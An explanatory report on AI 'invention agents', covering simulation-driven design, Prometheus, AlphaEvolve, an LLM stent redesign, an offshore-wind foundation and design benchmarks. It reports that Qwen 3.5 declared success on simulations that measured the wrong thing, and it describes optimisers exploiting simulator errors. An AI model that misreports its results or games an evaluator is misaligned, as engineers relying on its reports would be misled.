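# What AI systems that automate invention could and could not do

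## What an invention agent is and why simulation might be enough

An invention agent is a general-purpose AI system that takes a description of a problem, such as the need for a lighter aircraft bracket or a cheaper battery, and returns a design that a workshop could build. The design has passed tests, mostly in simulation, and comes with evidence that it would work. The term is a working label, since the literature has no settled name or definition for such a system.

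Engineers have used computer-aided design (CAD) software for decades to record the shape of a part. They also use simulators, programs that predict from physical equations or data how a design would behave, to estimate whether the part would break or overheat. People still decide what to try, set up each simulation, interpret the result and choose the next attempt. An invention agent would do all of these steps. How much this would speed up invention depends on how much physical testing remains. Where simulated tests are trustworthy, more computing power produces more inventions. Elsewhere, the pace depends on laboratories and test stands, because a fatigue test or a clinical trial takes the same time however good the designer is.

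### Five steps from a need to a product

Suppose a company holds an instrument to a wall with a solid aluminium bar that is 200 mm long, 40 mm wide and 20 mm high. The bar weighs 432 g, and the company wants a lighter one.

The work begins with a problem specification, which states what the design must do and within which limits, precisely enough to test. Here the bracket must fit the same space and carry 500 newtons (roughly the weight of 50 kg) at its free end without bending more than 1 mm there. The stress in the metal must stay below half the level at which aluminium deforms permanently, and the bracket must weigh less than 250 g.

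The agent then generates candidate designs. For a bar with one end fixed, a textbook formula gives the bend at the other end as FL³/(3EI). F is the load, L is the length and E is the stiffness of the material, about 69 gigapascals for aluminium. I depends on the cross-section and grows quickly as material moves away from the middle. For a solid rectangle of width b and height h, it equals bh³/12. By this formula the existing bar bends 0.72 mm, so it is stiffer than it needs to be. Narrowing it to 29 mm increases the bend to just under 1 mm and cuts the weight to 313 g, which is still too heavy. No uniform solid bar in that space can be lighter and still stiff enough. A hollow tube with the original outer dimensions and walls 3.2 mm thick also bends just under 1 mm, and it weighs 185 g.

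The agent tests the candidates in simulation, drops those that fail, alters the others and repeats the process. Anything that scores a candidate is an evaluator, whether it is a simulator, a proof checker, a laboratory test or a clinical trial. For a straight tube, the textbook formula is enough, and it gives a peak stress of about 51 megapascals against a limit of about 138. For a bracket with holes and ribs, engineers use finite-element simulation, which divides the object into many small pieces and calculates the stress, heat or similar quantity in each.

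Next a workshop builds a prototype, hangs the load on it and measures how far it bends. Suppose the tube bends 1.2 mm. The formula was for a perfectly rigid wall, but real bolts stretch and walls flex slightly. Engineers call the gap between what a simulator predicts and what the object does model error. They thicken the tube or correct the simulation, then test again.

Production comes last and can change the design again. A factory has to make thousands of tubes from metal whose strength varies from batch to batch, at a price the customer will pay. Pushing hot aluminium through a die is cheap, for instance, but it only makes shapes with a constant cross-section. A bracket for an aircraft also needs a regulator's approval.

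### Discovery, optimisation and single-purpose tools

A discovery establishes a fact, such as the temperature at which an alloy loses its strength, and an invention puts facts to use. In practice the two overlap, because an inventor who needs a property that nobody has measured has to measure it.

Narrowing the bar from 40 mm to 29 mm was optimisation within a fixed design, because a person had already chosen a solid bar and only a dimension changed. Replacing the bar with a tube was a modest change to the design itself. The line between the two is blurry and depends on how much a person decided beforehand. A program that could adjust wall thickness, for example, would reach the tube by optimisation alone. An invention agent starts from the need and leaves as much as possible open, including whether the instrument should hang on a bracket at all.

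An invention agent is also more general than tools such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. AlphaFold does this one task very well, but it does not take a medical need and return a treatment. An invention agent could use AlphaFold during a project, just as it could use a finite-element program.

A "superhuman" invention agent is better than the best human teams at finding designs, but it doesn't have access to facts that nobody has measured. If no laboratory has tested how a new alloy cracks after ten years in seawater, the agent lacks that data too. It might estimate the answer from theory more cleverly than people can, pick a design that avoids the alloy, or identify the cheapest experiment that would settle the question. The central dispute about these systems is how far such cleverness can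 substitute for measurement.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In his influential 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a growing range of systems that each carry out bounded tasks, including developing new services. Many earlier writers had pictured a single agent with its own goals. In Drexler's view, an invention agent is a service that receives a specification, uses a limited amount of computation and delivers a design, without needing lasting goals.

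In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a broader concept on his blog *Cold Takes*. His PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", is any AI system or collection of systems that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It therefore includes discovery and experiments as well as invention and design. Karnofsky argued that PASTA could bring radical technologies quickly. An invention agent is narrower, and someone can expect good ones soon without accepting that conclusion.

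### Prometheus and the "artificial general engineer"

The best-funded attempt to build something of this kind is Prometheus, a company that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos runs with Vik Bajaj, a scientist and former Google X executive. In a television interview in May 2026, Bezos said the company was developing an "artificial general engineer", which GeekWire (2026) reported he likened to a very modern form of CAD. He said it had nothing to do with robotics.

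Prometheus came out of secrecy on 11 June 2026. It had raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion and employed about 150 people, according to Hoffman (2026), in *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* reports that an earlier round had brought in $6.2 billion, with Bezos as the largest backer. By 17 November, when Bezos and Bajaj appeared at a conference in Menlo Park, California, the staff had grown to about 250. Bezos put the total raised at about $14.5 billion, less than the sum of the two rounds. The June figure included some earlier funding commitments, which explains part of the difference, according to 宇航猿 (2026), in *估值 410 亿美元，贝佐斯打造「物理世界的 OpenAI」*.

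Bezos told Hoffman that he wanted to turn a project that takes 100 engineers ten years into one that takes ten engineers one year. That would cut labour a hundredfold, from 1,000 engineer-years to ten. As an example, he told Axios that a customer who asks a manufacturer for the same jet engine with 10% more thrust may be starting a ten-year programme, because the product is so complex.

At the November conference he made a larger claim about one part of the work. *Jeff Bezos explică de ce AI-ul actual nu poate construi obiecte fizice* (HotNews.ro) reports him saying that designing an analogue chip, a radio or a valve used to occupy 10 to 20 people for six to nine months, and that the company's tools now finish in 12 hours. In calendar time, that is about 365 to 550 times faster. Accounts differ on what the tools finish. *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO* (Faisal, 2026) describes the output of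 the 12 hours as simulations, while 宇航猿 describes it as the design work. Bajaj said at the same event that setting up a physical simulation often takes engineers days or weeks, so a tool that only automated the setup would save a lot of time without inventing anything. Prometheus has published no designs or measurements that would let an outsider check the claim.

Making design 400 times faster need not make a whole programme even ten times faster. If design takes up a share p of a programme's time and becomes k times faster, the whole programme becomes 1/(1 − p + p/k) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. A ten-year engine programme that spends half its time on design would still take about five years with k at 400. To make the programme ten times faster, the tools would have to speed up more than nine-tenths of the schedule, including much of the prototyping, testing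 and manufacture.

The other public evidence is a demonstration that 宇航猿 described. An engineer who had worked on NASA's Mars helicopter gave the system a one-sentence request to redesign it. The system compared a four-rotor craft, a craft with two rotors on one axis and a fixed-wing aircraft. It chose the two-rotor design, which is close to what NASA flew, and calculated blade dimensions for the thin Martian air. It also drew up requirements and returned questions where the engineer's intent was unclear. It apparently handled the first steps of a project, including the specification. But NASA's design has been public for years, and Prometheus has not disclosed what the system's training data contained, so the system may have partly imitated that design. Even without imitation, matching a known answer would not show superhuman ability.

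Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, is testing the tools on two projects. It is not a neutral judge, because its chief executive sits on the Prometheus board, according to businessnovinite.bg's *Безос иска да съкрати години инженерна работа с AI стартъп*. In the same article, which relays a *New York Times* interview, Bezos concedes that the vision will take many more years of hard work. As of late November, Faisal reported no public product, announced customers or release date.

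Prometheus's founders acknowledged to Axios that there is no manufacturing equivalent of the internet to train on. Bajaj told Hoffman that the company makes most of its data itself and gets some from elsewhere, including test results from manufacturers he would not name. 宇航猿 reported that much of the data the company makes comes from its own physics simulations. Prometheus uses this data to train surrogate models, which are fast models that imitate a slow simulator or an experiment. A surrogate trained only on simulated data reproduces the simulator's errors and adds its own, so the real test results may matter more than their share of the data suggests.

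### The argument that simulation is enough

Simulation is enough, in the strong sense, when the first physical build merely confirms the simulated result and does not send anyone back to redesign. The case that an invention agent could reach that point rests on five premises:

1. People can write the need as a testable specification.
2. Search can find a design that passes.
3. Simulators predict behaviour well enough, at an affordable cost.
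4. They still do so for designs that the agent chose because they scored well.
5. A manufacturer can make the passing design, and whoever must approve it will do so.

The argument requires all five conditions to hold. If each held in nine out of ten projects, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 59% of projects. Different conditions will also fail in different fields, so a field may easily satisfy four and still depend on experiments because it fails the fifth.

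The premise about specifications is partly supported by ordinary practice, since engineers already write detailed requirements for aircraft and bridges, and suppliers bid against them. But people leave things out. The requirements for the wall bracket did not include vibration, and a tube vibrates at a different frequency from a solid bar. If a nearby motor runs at the tube's frequency, the instrument will shake even though the bracket meets every requirement. Needs such as a comfortable chair or relief from chronic pain are even harder to specify, because the final test is a person's own report.

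Superhuman ability would help most directly with search. Checking a candidate design usually takes less effort than thinking of it, so a program that checks millions can find designs that a human team never reaches. It still cannot try every combination, because a part with 30 dimensions, each with ten possible values, allows 10³⁰ of them. The agent therefore has to propose good candidates from the start. Search also cannot meet requirements that no design can satisfy. For example, no arrangement of aluminium in the bracket's space would meet the stiffness limit at 20 g.

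The argument for trusting simulators is that engineers know the relevant physics for many products and can calculate its consequences. Computing time limits how many designs they can simulate. If one simulation takes an hour, 100,000 candidates take more than eleven years on one machine, or about four days on 1,000 machines. A surrogate model may cut the total to minutes, with some loss of accuracy. How much accuracy is needed depends on the specification. A 5% error is harmless in a bracket with a wide safety margin but too large for one that has to be 3% better than its rival.

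A simulator can be accurate for most designs but wrong about the one that scores best. Suppose it treats every weld as perfect. The error matters little for an ordinary bracket, which has two or three welds. But a search for the lightest bracket will drift towards lattices of thin struts with dozens of welds, because the score doesn't penalise welds, and it will end near the design for which the error matters most. Such a design is an exploit, meaning that it scores well because of an error in the specification or the simulator, not because it works. Human engineers run the same risk, but they try fewer candidates and tend to distrust odd shapes. A stronger search finds more designs that exploit the simulator's errors, but a system with better judgement about physics might recognise and discard them.

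A design that has passed must still be manufactured and approved, and precision casting shows how difficult that can be. Bezos, as reported by 宇航猿, described skilled workers who look for cracks in X-ray images of the finished metal, use their experience to add insulation to parts of the mould, and cast the part again. Many of the factories have no digital monitoring, so the data needed to build a simulator of the process do not exist. An agent could avoid the problem by choosing parts that need no casting, but the engine might be worse.

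In a weaker version of the argument, the first build doesn't have to work, and a few experiments are still necessary. The simulator screens out most candidates, workshops build a handful, and the measurements are used to correct both the design and the simulator. The simulator can then be much less accurate, because it only has to be right often enough to reduce the number of builds. Exploits are also acceptable if a test catches them before customers do. This version is enough for Bezos's goal of a tenfold gain, since a year still leaves time for some prototypes.

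Running fewer experiments does not always speed up invention. If a team builds 20 prototypes one after another, at two months each, development takes 40 months, and an agent that cuts the number to three saves almost three years. But if the team has to show that a coating lasts five years outdoors, it can test 20 samples at the same time, so testing only three saves money but no time, unless a quicker test can predict the five-year result. A stage like this is an empirical bottleneck, which means that experiments set its pace and more computation or intelligence does not replace them.

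## How well agents design when a simulator is supplied

The premise that search can find a passing design is easier to test than the others, because researchers can give an agent a specification and a simulator and take the simulator's score as final. Most agents in these tests run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and work in a loop. The LLM proposes a design, a program simulates it, and the LLM uses the results to revise it.

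### Search with an exact evaluator

The loop has had its clearest successes in mathematics and computing, where an evaluator can be exactly right. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in May 2025, writes and improves computer programs. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). An LLM then proposes changes to the code, the evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database stores the best correct ones for the next round to build on. The database also keeps some variety, for example by letting separate groups of programs evolve side by side, because a search that kept only the top scorer could get stuck on one idea.

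*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the goal as p* = arg max V(p), which means finding the program p with the highest score V(p). V is exact for some problems, such as multiplying two 4×4 tables of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Anyone can confirm by algebra that this method always gives the right answer, so there is no model error.

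*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems, and beat it on about 20%. It fell short on about a quarter of them, even with perfect feedback. Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it cut "write amplification", the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes for each request, by 20%. That is a company's claim about its own product, but engineers can measure such a gain directly on a running system. For power grids, Google claims only that AlphaEvolve showed the potential to stabilise them in simulations. Cloud customers have had general access since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

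Later systems mostly change how the search works. ShinkaEvolve filters out near-duplicate programs before testing them, and on several tasks it found record solutions with as few as 150 samples, as *The Little Scientist* also reports. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover keep training the LLM on the problem while they search. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system of the same name that lets a coding agent decide what to try next, whereas AlphaEvolve follows a search procedure that people designed. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve to the problem of placing as many ones as possible in a grid without forming certain patterns. A computer can also check solutions to this problem exactly.

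*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* points out that this kind of search works only in fields that have an evaluator. Much of engineering has one, but it is slower and less accurate. If each simulation takes two hours, even 150 samples take 12.5 days on one machine.

### Redesigning a stent in 15 simulations

In November 2026, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues tested how far an agent gets with only 15 simulations (*AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, 2026). They had it redesign a stent, a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A doctor inserts the stent on a balloon, then inflates the balloon to open the stent's zigzag struts. The metal deforms most at the bends in the zigzag, called crowns. This stent is made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but tolerates less strain than the alloys in permanent stents. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship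 model, had to lower the strain in the 60 crowns. The expanded stent had to be as wide inside as the original, shorten no more and use no more metal.

The agent wrote short files that set as many as roughly 1,650 values in the stent's CAD model, from the width of all the struts down to a small bump on the edge of one crown. It could check whether a file produced a valid shape without running a simulation. A finite-element simulation of the expansion then took about two hours. The agent submitted up to three designs at a time, each with its reasons and a prediction of the results. It then received a table of strains for every crown, and it could analyse the full simulation data with its own code.

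Few automatic methods can work under these conditions. Before it can begin, one classical family of optimisers needs one more simulation than there are adjustable values, which here means more than 1,600 simulations. Industrial shape optimisers can shift every point on a part's surface after each simulation, but they do so in small steps and cannot change proportions such as the length of a strut. Gradient methods could in principle calculate the effect of all 1,650 values with about as much computation as one extra simulation, but no off-the-shelf version handles this combination of permanent deformation, contact and a new mesh for every design.

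The score was the 90th percentile of the crown strains, the level that only six of the 60 crowns exceed. The agent lowered it by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. When the researchers rebuilt four designs with practically identical dimensions, the scores moved by at most 0.003, so the improvement is far larger than the noise. The LLM calls cost $19, and the run took 35 hours.

Three-quarters of the improvement came from the first round, in which the agent compared three ideas. Making the struts much longer cut the score by 15% but left the stent too narrow. Widening the narrow tips of the crowns and shortening the struts made the strain worse. Moving metal around the edge of each crown cut the score by 24%. The agent spent the remaining rounds refining that idea and lengthening the struts by about a fifth. The final inner diameter is only 0.003 mm above the minimum. The simulation left out manufacturing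 tolerances, so a small cutting error could push a real stent below that minimum.

The search was easier than the figure of 1,650 values suggests. The agent set as many as 1,200 of them in a single design, but it mostly gave whole families of crowns the same shape, so most of the later designs can be described with only 27 to 40 values. A classical optimiser could search that many values, given enough simulations, but a person would first have to decide which crowns should share a shape. The agent made that decision itself, which is better evidence of design ability than the number of values.

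On the same budget, the industrial shape optimiser Tosca improved the original stent by 10% within three simulations, but its scores then got slightly worse. The comparison favours the agent in some ways, because Tosca was minimising peak stress instead of the score and was given only one of the limits, the amount of metal. Two set-ups closer to the real objective did not beat the original design in the simulations the researchers ran, though they accept that an expert might get more out of the tool. Tosca did much better when it started from an improved design. In an earlier single reply, GPT-6 Astra had proposed struts of uniform width, which cut the score by 7.5%, and Tosca took that design to 20% below the original. The best arrangement for a manufacturer may be to have an agent choose the proportions and an optimiser make the fine adjustments.

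### Did the agent use the simulation results?

An LLM is trained on a lot of text about stents, so it might improve a design using that knowledge and ignore the simulations. To test this, Starostina and colleagues restarted the agent from stored points in the run, twice with the real simulation results and twice with results shuffled between similar crowns. The shuffled results looked plausible but put the highest strains in the wrong places.

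After the first round, the agent named the crowns it expected to be most strained in its next designs, 18 in all for each version of the data. With real results, 12 of the 18 were among the five crowns that had been most strained in the simulation. With shuffled results, only one was, while 14 were among the five that the shuffled data listed as most strained. Later in the run, when the agent was correcting individual crowns, it changed the most strained ones in both continuations with real results but in neither continuation with shuffled results.

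So the agent did read the results, at least for these detailed corrections. The test is small, though, and one result is puzzling. If the agent had simply followed the numbers, shuffling the data should have moved its main reinforcement to the crowns that looked most strained. Instead, the agent changed settings for the whole stent.

General knowledge mattered too, especially at the start. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same numbers with every mention of a stent removed, it proposed a useless change, moving a connecting link away from a crown that looked highly strained only because of how the simulation held the stent in place. When it was told the object was a stent but given no table of crown strains, it proposed the same kind of change as when it had both, but only about half as large.

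### A more detailed simulation of the stent

The two-hour simulation leaves out crimping, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. It also leaves out the damage that builds up when metal bends one way and then back. Starostina and colleagues therefore had one of the agent's designs tested in a separate model that includes both and takes 17 to 39 hours. The design came from the earlier sessions in which they developed the method, and it had scored 25% better than the original in the two-hour simulation.

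In the detailed model, the crown strain was 14% lower than the original design's, so a little over half of the improvement remained. The two models also assume different magnesium alloys, so crimping and damage may not explain the whole gap. The benefit at the weakest point was larger. This material starts to fail when tiny holes in the metal join up, which began once the new stent had opened to 16.1 mm, compared with 15.2 mm for the original. At full expansion, the worst spot had 63% less damage.

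Other measures got worse. The share of the metal that had reached this first stage of failure rose from 7.0% to 8.6%, because the design spreads the strain more widely. Crimping also needed about 16% more force, and the tips of facing crowns touched. The agent could not have known about the crimping problems because its simulator had no crimping step.

The design with the 32% gain has not gone through the detailed model. The researchers also built no physical stent, whereas engineers have built and fired rocket engines designed by software. The original stent came from an openly published research design, and a commercial stent might leave less room for improvement.

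### Smaller problems and classical optimisers

The agent's advantage was less clear on a problem with only four adjustable values. Starostina and colleagues reduced the stent to a single crown, allowed 12 simulations after the initial one, and compared LLMs with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model fitted to the earlier results. Over five runs, Bayesian optimisation lowered the strain by 8.6% to 15.4%, with a median of 10.2%.

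Nine LLM sessions used all 12 simulations and reached between 10.1% and 22.3%. GPT-6 Astra ran once and reached 19.3%. The researchers had decided in advance that an LLM would count as better if it beat the median Bayesian run in at least two of three sessions. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, met that standard. Another ten sessions stopped early, mostly because they hit a spending limit, and gained at most 6.2%.

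LLMs did better on a plate with a hole, which had up to 26 adjustable values. The plate is an example that comes with the Tosca software, and Tosca lowered its peak stress by 36%. Four models ran three times each. Nine of the 12 runs beat Tosca, and the best lowered the stress by 47%. Bayesian optimisation lowered it by 27%, but it could adjust only two values, which a person had picked.

These results suggest that LLMs help most when a design has many more adjustable values than the number of simulations the system can run. With only a handful of values, a good conventional optimiser can explore most of the possibilities without knowing any physics. But three problems are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways besides size.

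### A foundation for a floating wind turbine

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, August 2026) describes The AI Engineer, a system that designed a floating steel foundation for a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. The LLM has a different job here than it had with the stent. It turns written requirements into a specification, chooses which program to run next, and responds when a program fails or a design breaks a limit.

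Conventional optimisers do most of the searching. One starts with a block of material, removes material where it carries little load and adds it back where the stress is high. The system scales up the resulting layout for a 20-megawatt turbine. A second optimiser then adjusts the thickness and diameter of the steel tubes, and the Zwind simulator calculates the combined effect of wind, waves, moorings and the turbine's controls on the structure. The study is therefore better evidence about automating an engineering office's workflow than about an LLM's own ideas.

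An earlier system showed that LLMs can run such a workflow reliably. In *Engineering.ai*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) assigned aerodynamics, structures, noise and optimisation to separate agents under a "chief engineer" agent. They report that the system simulated more than 400 variations of a drone wing without a failed run or manual help, and that set-up time fell from weeks to hours. The wings used four standard profiles at different speeds and angles, so the agents mostly worked through a planned set of cases.

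The AI Engineer's foundation needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with 278 for the human design that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, a Chinese demonstration project called TuQiang. That saves 8.1% of the steel, or about 450 tonnes for the whole foundation, and the estimated cost per kilowatt is lower by the same percentage. More than 200 researchers and engineers worked on TuQiang for two years, but they were developing a complete demonstration unit, so their effort is not a fair measure of how much work the AI system saved.

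The comparison is between simulated designs, and each headline figure comes from a single run. Nobody has built the AI system's foundation. The researchers acknowledge that assessing impacts from breaking waves requires wave-tank tests or extremely compute-intensive calculations, and that claims about surviving typhoons need a full-scale prototype. The co-authors include two people close to the human design, TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation. So the baseline figures are probably accurate, but the team also knew which design it had to beat.

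### What the approval in principle covers

The China Classification Society, which sets and checks technical rules for ships and offshore structures, gave the foundation an "approval in principle". Its experts reviewed drawings and calculations for stability, strength, fatigue, motion and moorings, and asked three rounds of questions. Yu and colleagues answered with further analysis and design revisions, so the approved version includes changes made during the review. The study does not separate the system's contribution to those changes from the team's.

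An approval in principle means that a concept meets the relevant rules and is sound enough to develop further. It doesn't cover detailed design, welding and fabrication, installation at sea or final approval. It is still useful evidence, because outside specialists checked the concept for mistakes and approved it. But it doesn't show that the foundation would be cheaper than TuQiang, or that anyone could build it at the estimated cost.

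The researchers also claim that their "automated reviewer" can predict such approvals, but the evidence is thin. The reviewer is a formula that scores a design from 0 to 100 on capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score. Separate simulations check strength and stability. The team calibrated the formula on 11 existing projects, including TuQiang, and compared its scores with a second set of scores that the team had also produced, using published rules.

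The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If that figure was calculated from 11 pairs of scores, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The team also reports close agreement for 89% of the projects. No whole number of projects out of 11 gives 89%, but eight out of nine does, so some projects may be missing from the calculation.

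The only outside test was the classification society's review of one design, which had scored 91 against a pass mark of 85. The design passed the review. This result doesn't show whether a design that scored 70 would have failed, or whether other designs above 85 would pass. It is far too little evidence to justify relying on the formula to screen thousands of candidates.

### How much feedback and repetition help

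Each of the engineering studies describes one successful project, so a benchmark gives a better idea of how often LLMs succeed. *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) contains 520 design tasks from 14 fields, including choosing a drug dose that produces a given concentration in the blood, tuning a controller and laying out a heat exchanger. A simulator scores each answer, and the design has to come within 15% to 30% of its targets, depending on the difficulty.

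The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on 29.0% of tasks in the ten fields used for comparison when it had one attempt to design from scratch and no feedback. Most answers had the right format but the wrong numbers. An LLM may correctly state that a higher dose raises the concentration but be unable to calculate which dose reaches the target.

Feedback raised scores considerably. Sonnet 4.5 reached 66.5% with five rounds of revision, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.0% with 20, the best result. The low score for single attempts is therefore a poor guide to how an invention agent would perform, since it would always have a simulator. That score is more relevant to fields where tests are so expensive that an agent gets only one or two.

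Most models improved much less between the fifth round and the twentieth. In the benchmark, the LLMs tended to make small adjustments and seldom abandoned a failing approach. They usually did worse when given a starting design. On the nine fields that allow the comparison, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 73.3% of tasks from scratch and 68.3% when it had to modify an existing design. The stent agent avoided getting stuck on one approach by trying three different ideas in its first round. It is unclear whether it did so because GPT-6 Astra is a newer model or because the stent researchers invited it to submit several designs at once. The benchmark's simulators are also much simpler than the stent's, and most run in well under a second.

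Repeated attempts can make up for a mediocre average result. *An Agentic Framework for Autonomous Metamaterial Modeling and Inverse Design* (Lu, Malof and Padilla, 2025) describes a group of LLM agents, built at Duke University, that designs metamaterials. The response of these materials to light or radio waves depends more on their fine structure than on their chemistry. The agents gather simulated data, train a surrogate model on it, and then work backwards from the desired response to a structure.

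Over thousands of trials, the agents did worse on average than the laboratory's past doctoral students, but their best designs were comparable, according to the Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *"Virtual Scientists" Could Soon Unlock New Frontiers of Research* (2025). For a designer who needs only one good structure, the best result matters more than the average. If each trial has a probability p of producing an excellent design, the chance of at least one in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 300 trials with p at 1% give a 95% chance. Running many trials helps only if the evaluator can pick out the excellent design, and a design that exploits a flaw in the simulator may score just as well.

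The Duke result is also weaker evidence of invention than it sounds. The agents followed a method that the same laboratory had developed earlier, on problems it had already solved. They did the work of a graduate student who has good instructions, and the university describes the kind of problem they could automate as "straightforward but niche".

### What people still supplied

In all of these projects, people had turned the need into a problem that a computer could score before the agent began.

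| System | What people supplied | What the system decided |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Problem statement, starting program, evaluator | Changes to the program |
| Stent agent (Starostina and colleagues) | Editable geometry, simulation set-up, format of the results, objective and limits | Which ideas to try, and the values in the CAD model |
| The AI Engineer (Yu and colleagues) | Connections between programs, limits from design rules, reference projects | Which program to run and how to recover from failures; conventional optimisers set the dimensions |
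| Duke agents (Lu and colleagues) | Design method from earlier research | Code for the surrogate model, and when to generate more data |

Writing the specification can be slow even when the evaluator is exact. Users typically supply AlphaEvolve's evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using the system spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. They often didn't know what they had left out until they saw the results.

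The editable geometry supplied to an agent determines which designs it can reach. The stent agent could not change the number of rings or crowns, or choose which crowns had links between them. It also couldn't make a straight strut thinner than the crown beside it, a change that Tosca, which moves points on the surface directly, made when it improved the agent's early design. At the end of its run, the agent put independent strut widths first on its list of desired changes. The researchers had already added features at its request during development, including the edge bumps that produced most of the final improvement. An agent can therefore help to extend its own options, but in this study people decided whether to add them and did so between runs.

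Some LLMs can set up a simple simulation. Starostina and colleagues asked six of them to write a complete study of a metal bar whose best shape is known. Five succeeded in most of their sessions, though GPT-6 Astra had only one. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, succeeded in one session out of nine. In three others, its simulation ran but measured the wrong thing, for instance by leaving out the force pulling on the bar, and it still reported success. Because of such failures, the researchers did not let the agent set up the stent simulation, so nobody yet knows whether GPT-6 Astra could have done it.

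This preparation limits how general the systems are. Each new part needs its own editable geometry, which Starostina and colleagues describe as the most laborious piece to prepare. Yu and colleagues spent about three person-months connecting their programs and calibrating the reviewer. A company that designs many similar foundations can reuse that work for each one. For a single unusual part, the preparation could easily take longer than the search, which took a day and a half for the stent.

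## What simulation can predict and what it costs

Simulators scored the engineering designs in the previous section, so those scores are only as good as the simulators' predictions. How much an agent can rely on these predictions depends on whether engineers know the equations that govern the object, whether they know the inputs (such as the properties of the metal, the defects in it and the loads it will carry), and whether a computer can solve the equations within a design project's budget.

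### Known equations and uncertain inputs

Much of engineering relies on old, reliable equations. Maxwell's equations describe radio waves, linear elasticity describes how solids deform under modest loads, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe how air and water flow. *Computers and turbulence* (2019) argues that solving the Navier–Stokes equations in full is "essentially equivalent" to doing an experiment, because researchers trust the equations and understand the numerical errors so well. In chemistry, the Schrödinger equation governs the electrons that bind atoms together.

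Many properties that matter to a designer have no such equation. In principle, the growth of a crack in metal follows from the behaviour of atoms, but engineers use a formula fitted to tests. A common one is da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ, where a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and ΔK measures the swing in stress at the crack's tip during each cycle. The constants C and m come from tests on the particular alloy. An agent can apply the formula to a part of any shape, but only after somebody has tested the alloy it is made of.

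Even a good formula can predict badly if its inputs are uncertain. In many metals, cracks grow at a rate roughly proportional to the cube of the load, so loads 10% higher than expected make a crack grow 33% faster and shorten the part's life by about a quarter. The load that snaps a brittle part is inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length, so a flaw four times as long halves that load. A simulator can't identify which castings contain long flaws, so someone has to inspect them, or the designer has to assume the worst and accept a heavier part.

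The inputs to a simulation are uncertain even in careful laboratory work. The "NASA hump" is a smooth bump, 420 mm long, which researchers put in a wind tunnel to create a standard test for flow simulators. To simulate it in *Wall-Resolved Large-Eddy Simulation of Flow Separation Over NASA Wall-Mounted Hump*, Uzun and Malik needed the thickness of the slow layer of air approaching the hump. The experimenters had reported 7,200 in the usual dimensionless units, but their velocity measurements implied about 6,450 and their friction measurements about 5,000. Uzun and Malik learned that the discrepancy mattered little only by running two simulations with different assumptions about the incoming air, which gave almost the same flow behind the hump.

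### The cost of an exact solution

The amount of computation needed to simulate a flow depends on its Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is the speed, L is the size of the object, and ν is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. The flow is smooth at low Reynolds numbers, but at high ones it breaks up into eddies, which break up into smaller eddies. A car 4.6 m long travelling at 140 km/h has a Reynolds number of about 12 million.

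Direct numerical simulation calculates every eddy. The smallest eddies are roughly Re^(3/4) times smaller than the largest, where Re is the Reynolds number, so the grid needs about Re^(3/4) points in each of three directions, or Re^(9/4) in total. The number of time steps also grows as Re^(3/4), so the total computation grows as Re³, as *Anomalous Scaling of Structure Functions and Dynamic Constraints on Turbulence Simulations* explains. A thousandfold rise in the Reynolds number multiplies the computation by a billion. For flow along a plate, Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, got a slightly lower exponent of 2.91 by letting the grid spacing follow the local size of the smallest eddies, which reduces that factor to about 540 million.

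The method has therefore advanced slowly. The first direct simulation of turbulent flow in a channel appeared in 1987 and used four million grid points. By 2019, according to *Computers and turbulence*, researchers were running one at a Reynolds number 56 times as high. The scaling rule for channels implies that this simulation needed about 3.5 million times as many operations.

The computing time needed for accurate quantum chemistry grows even faster. Chemists usually check other methods against CCSD(T), a "coupled cluster" method whose computing time grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, according to *Finding the best density functionals for water* (2025). Doubling the size multiplies the time by 2⁷ = 128. If a small molecule takes an hour, one ten times larger takes ten million hours on the same machine, or more than 1,100 years. Versions that treat distant electrons more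 crudely are much faster, but the errors they introduce grow with the size of the molecule, according to *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials* (2025).

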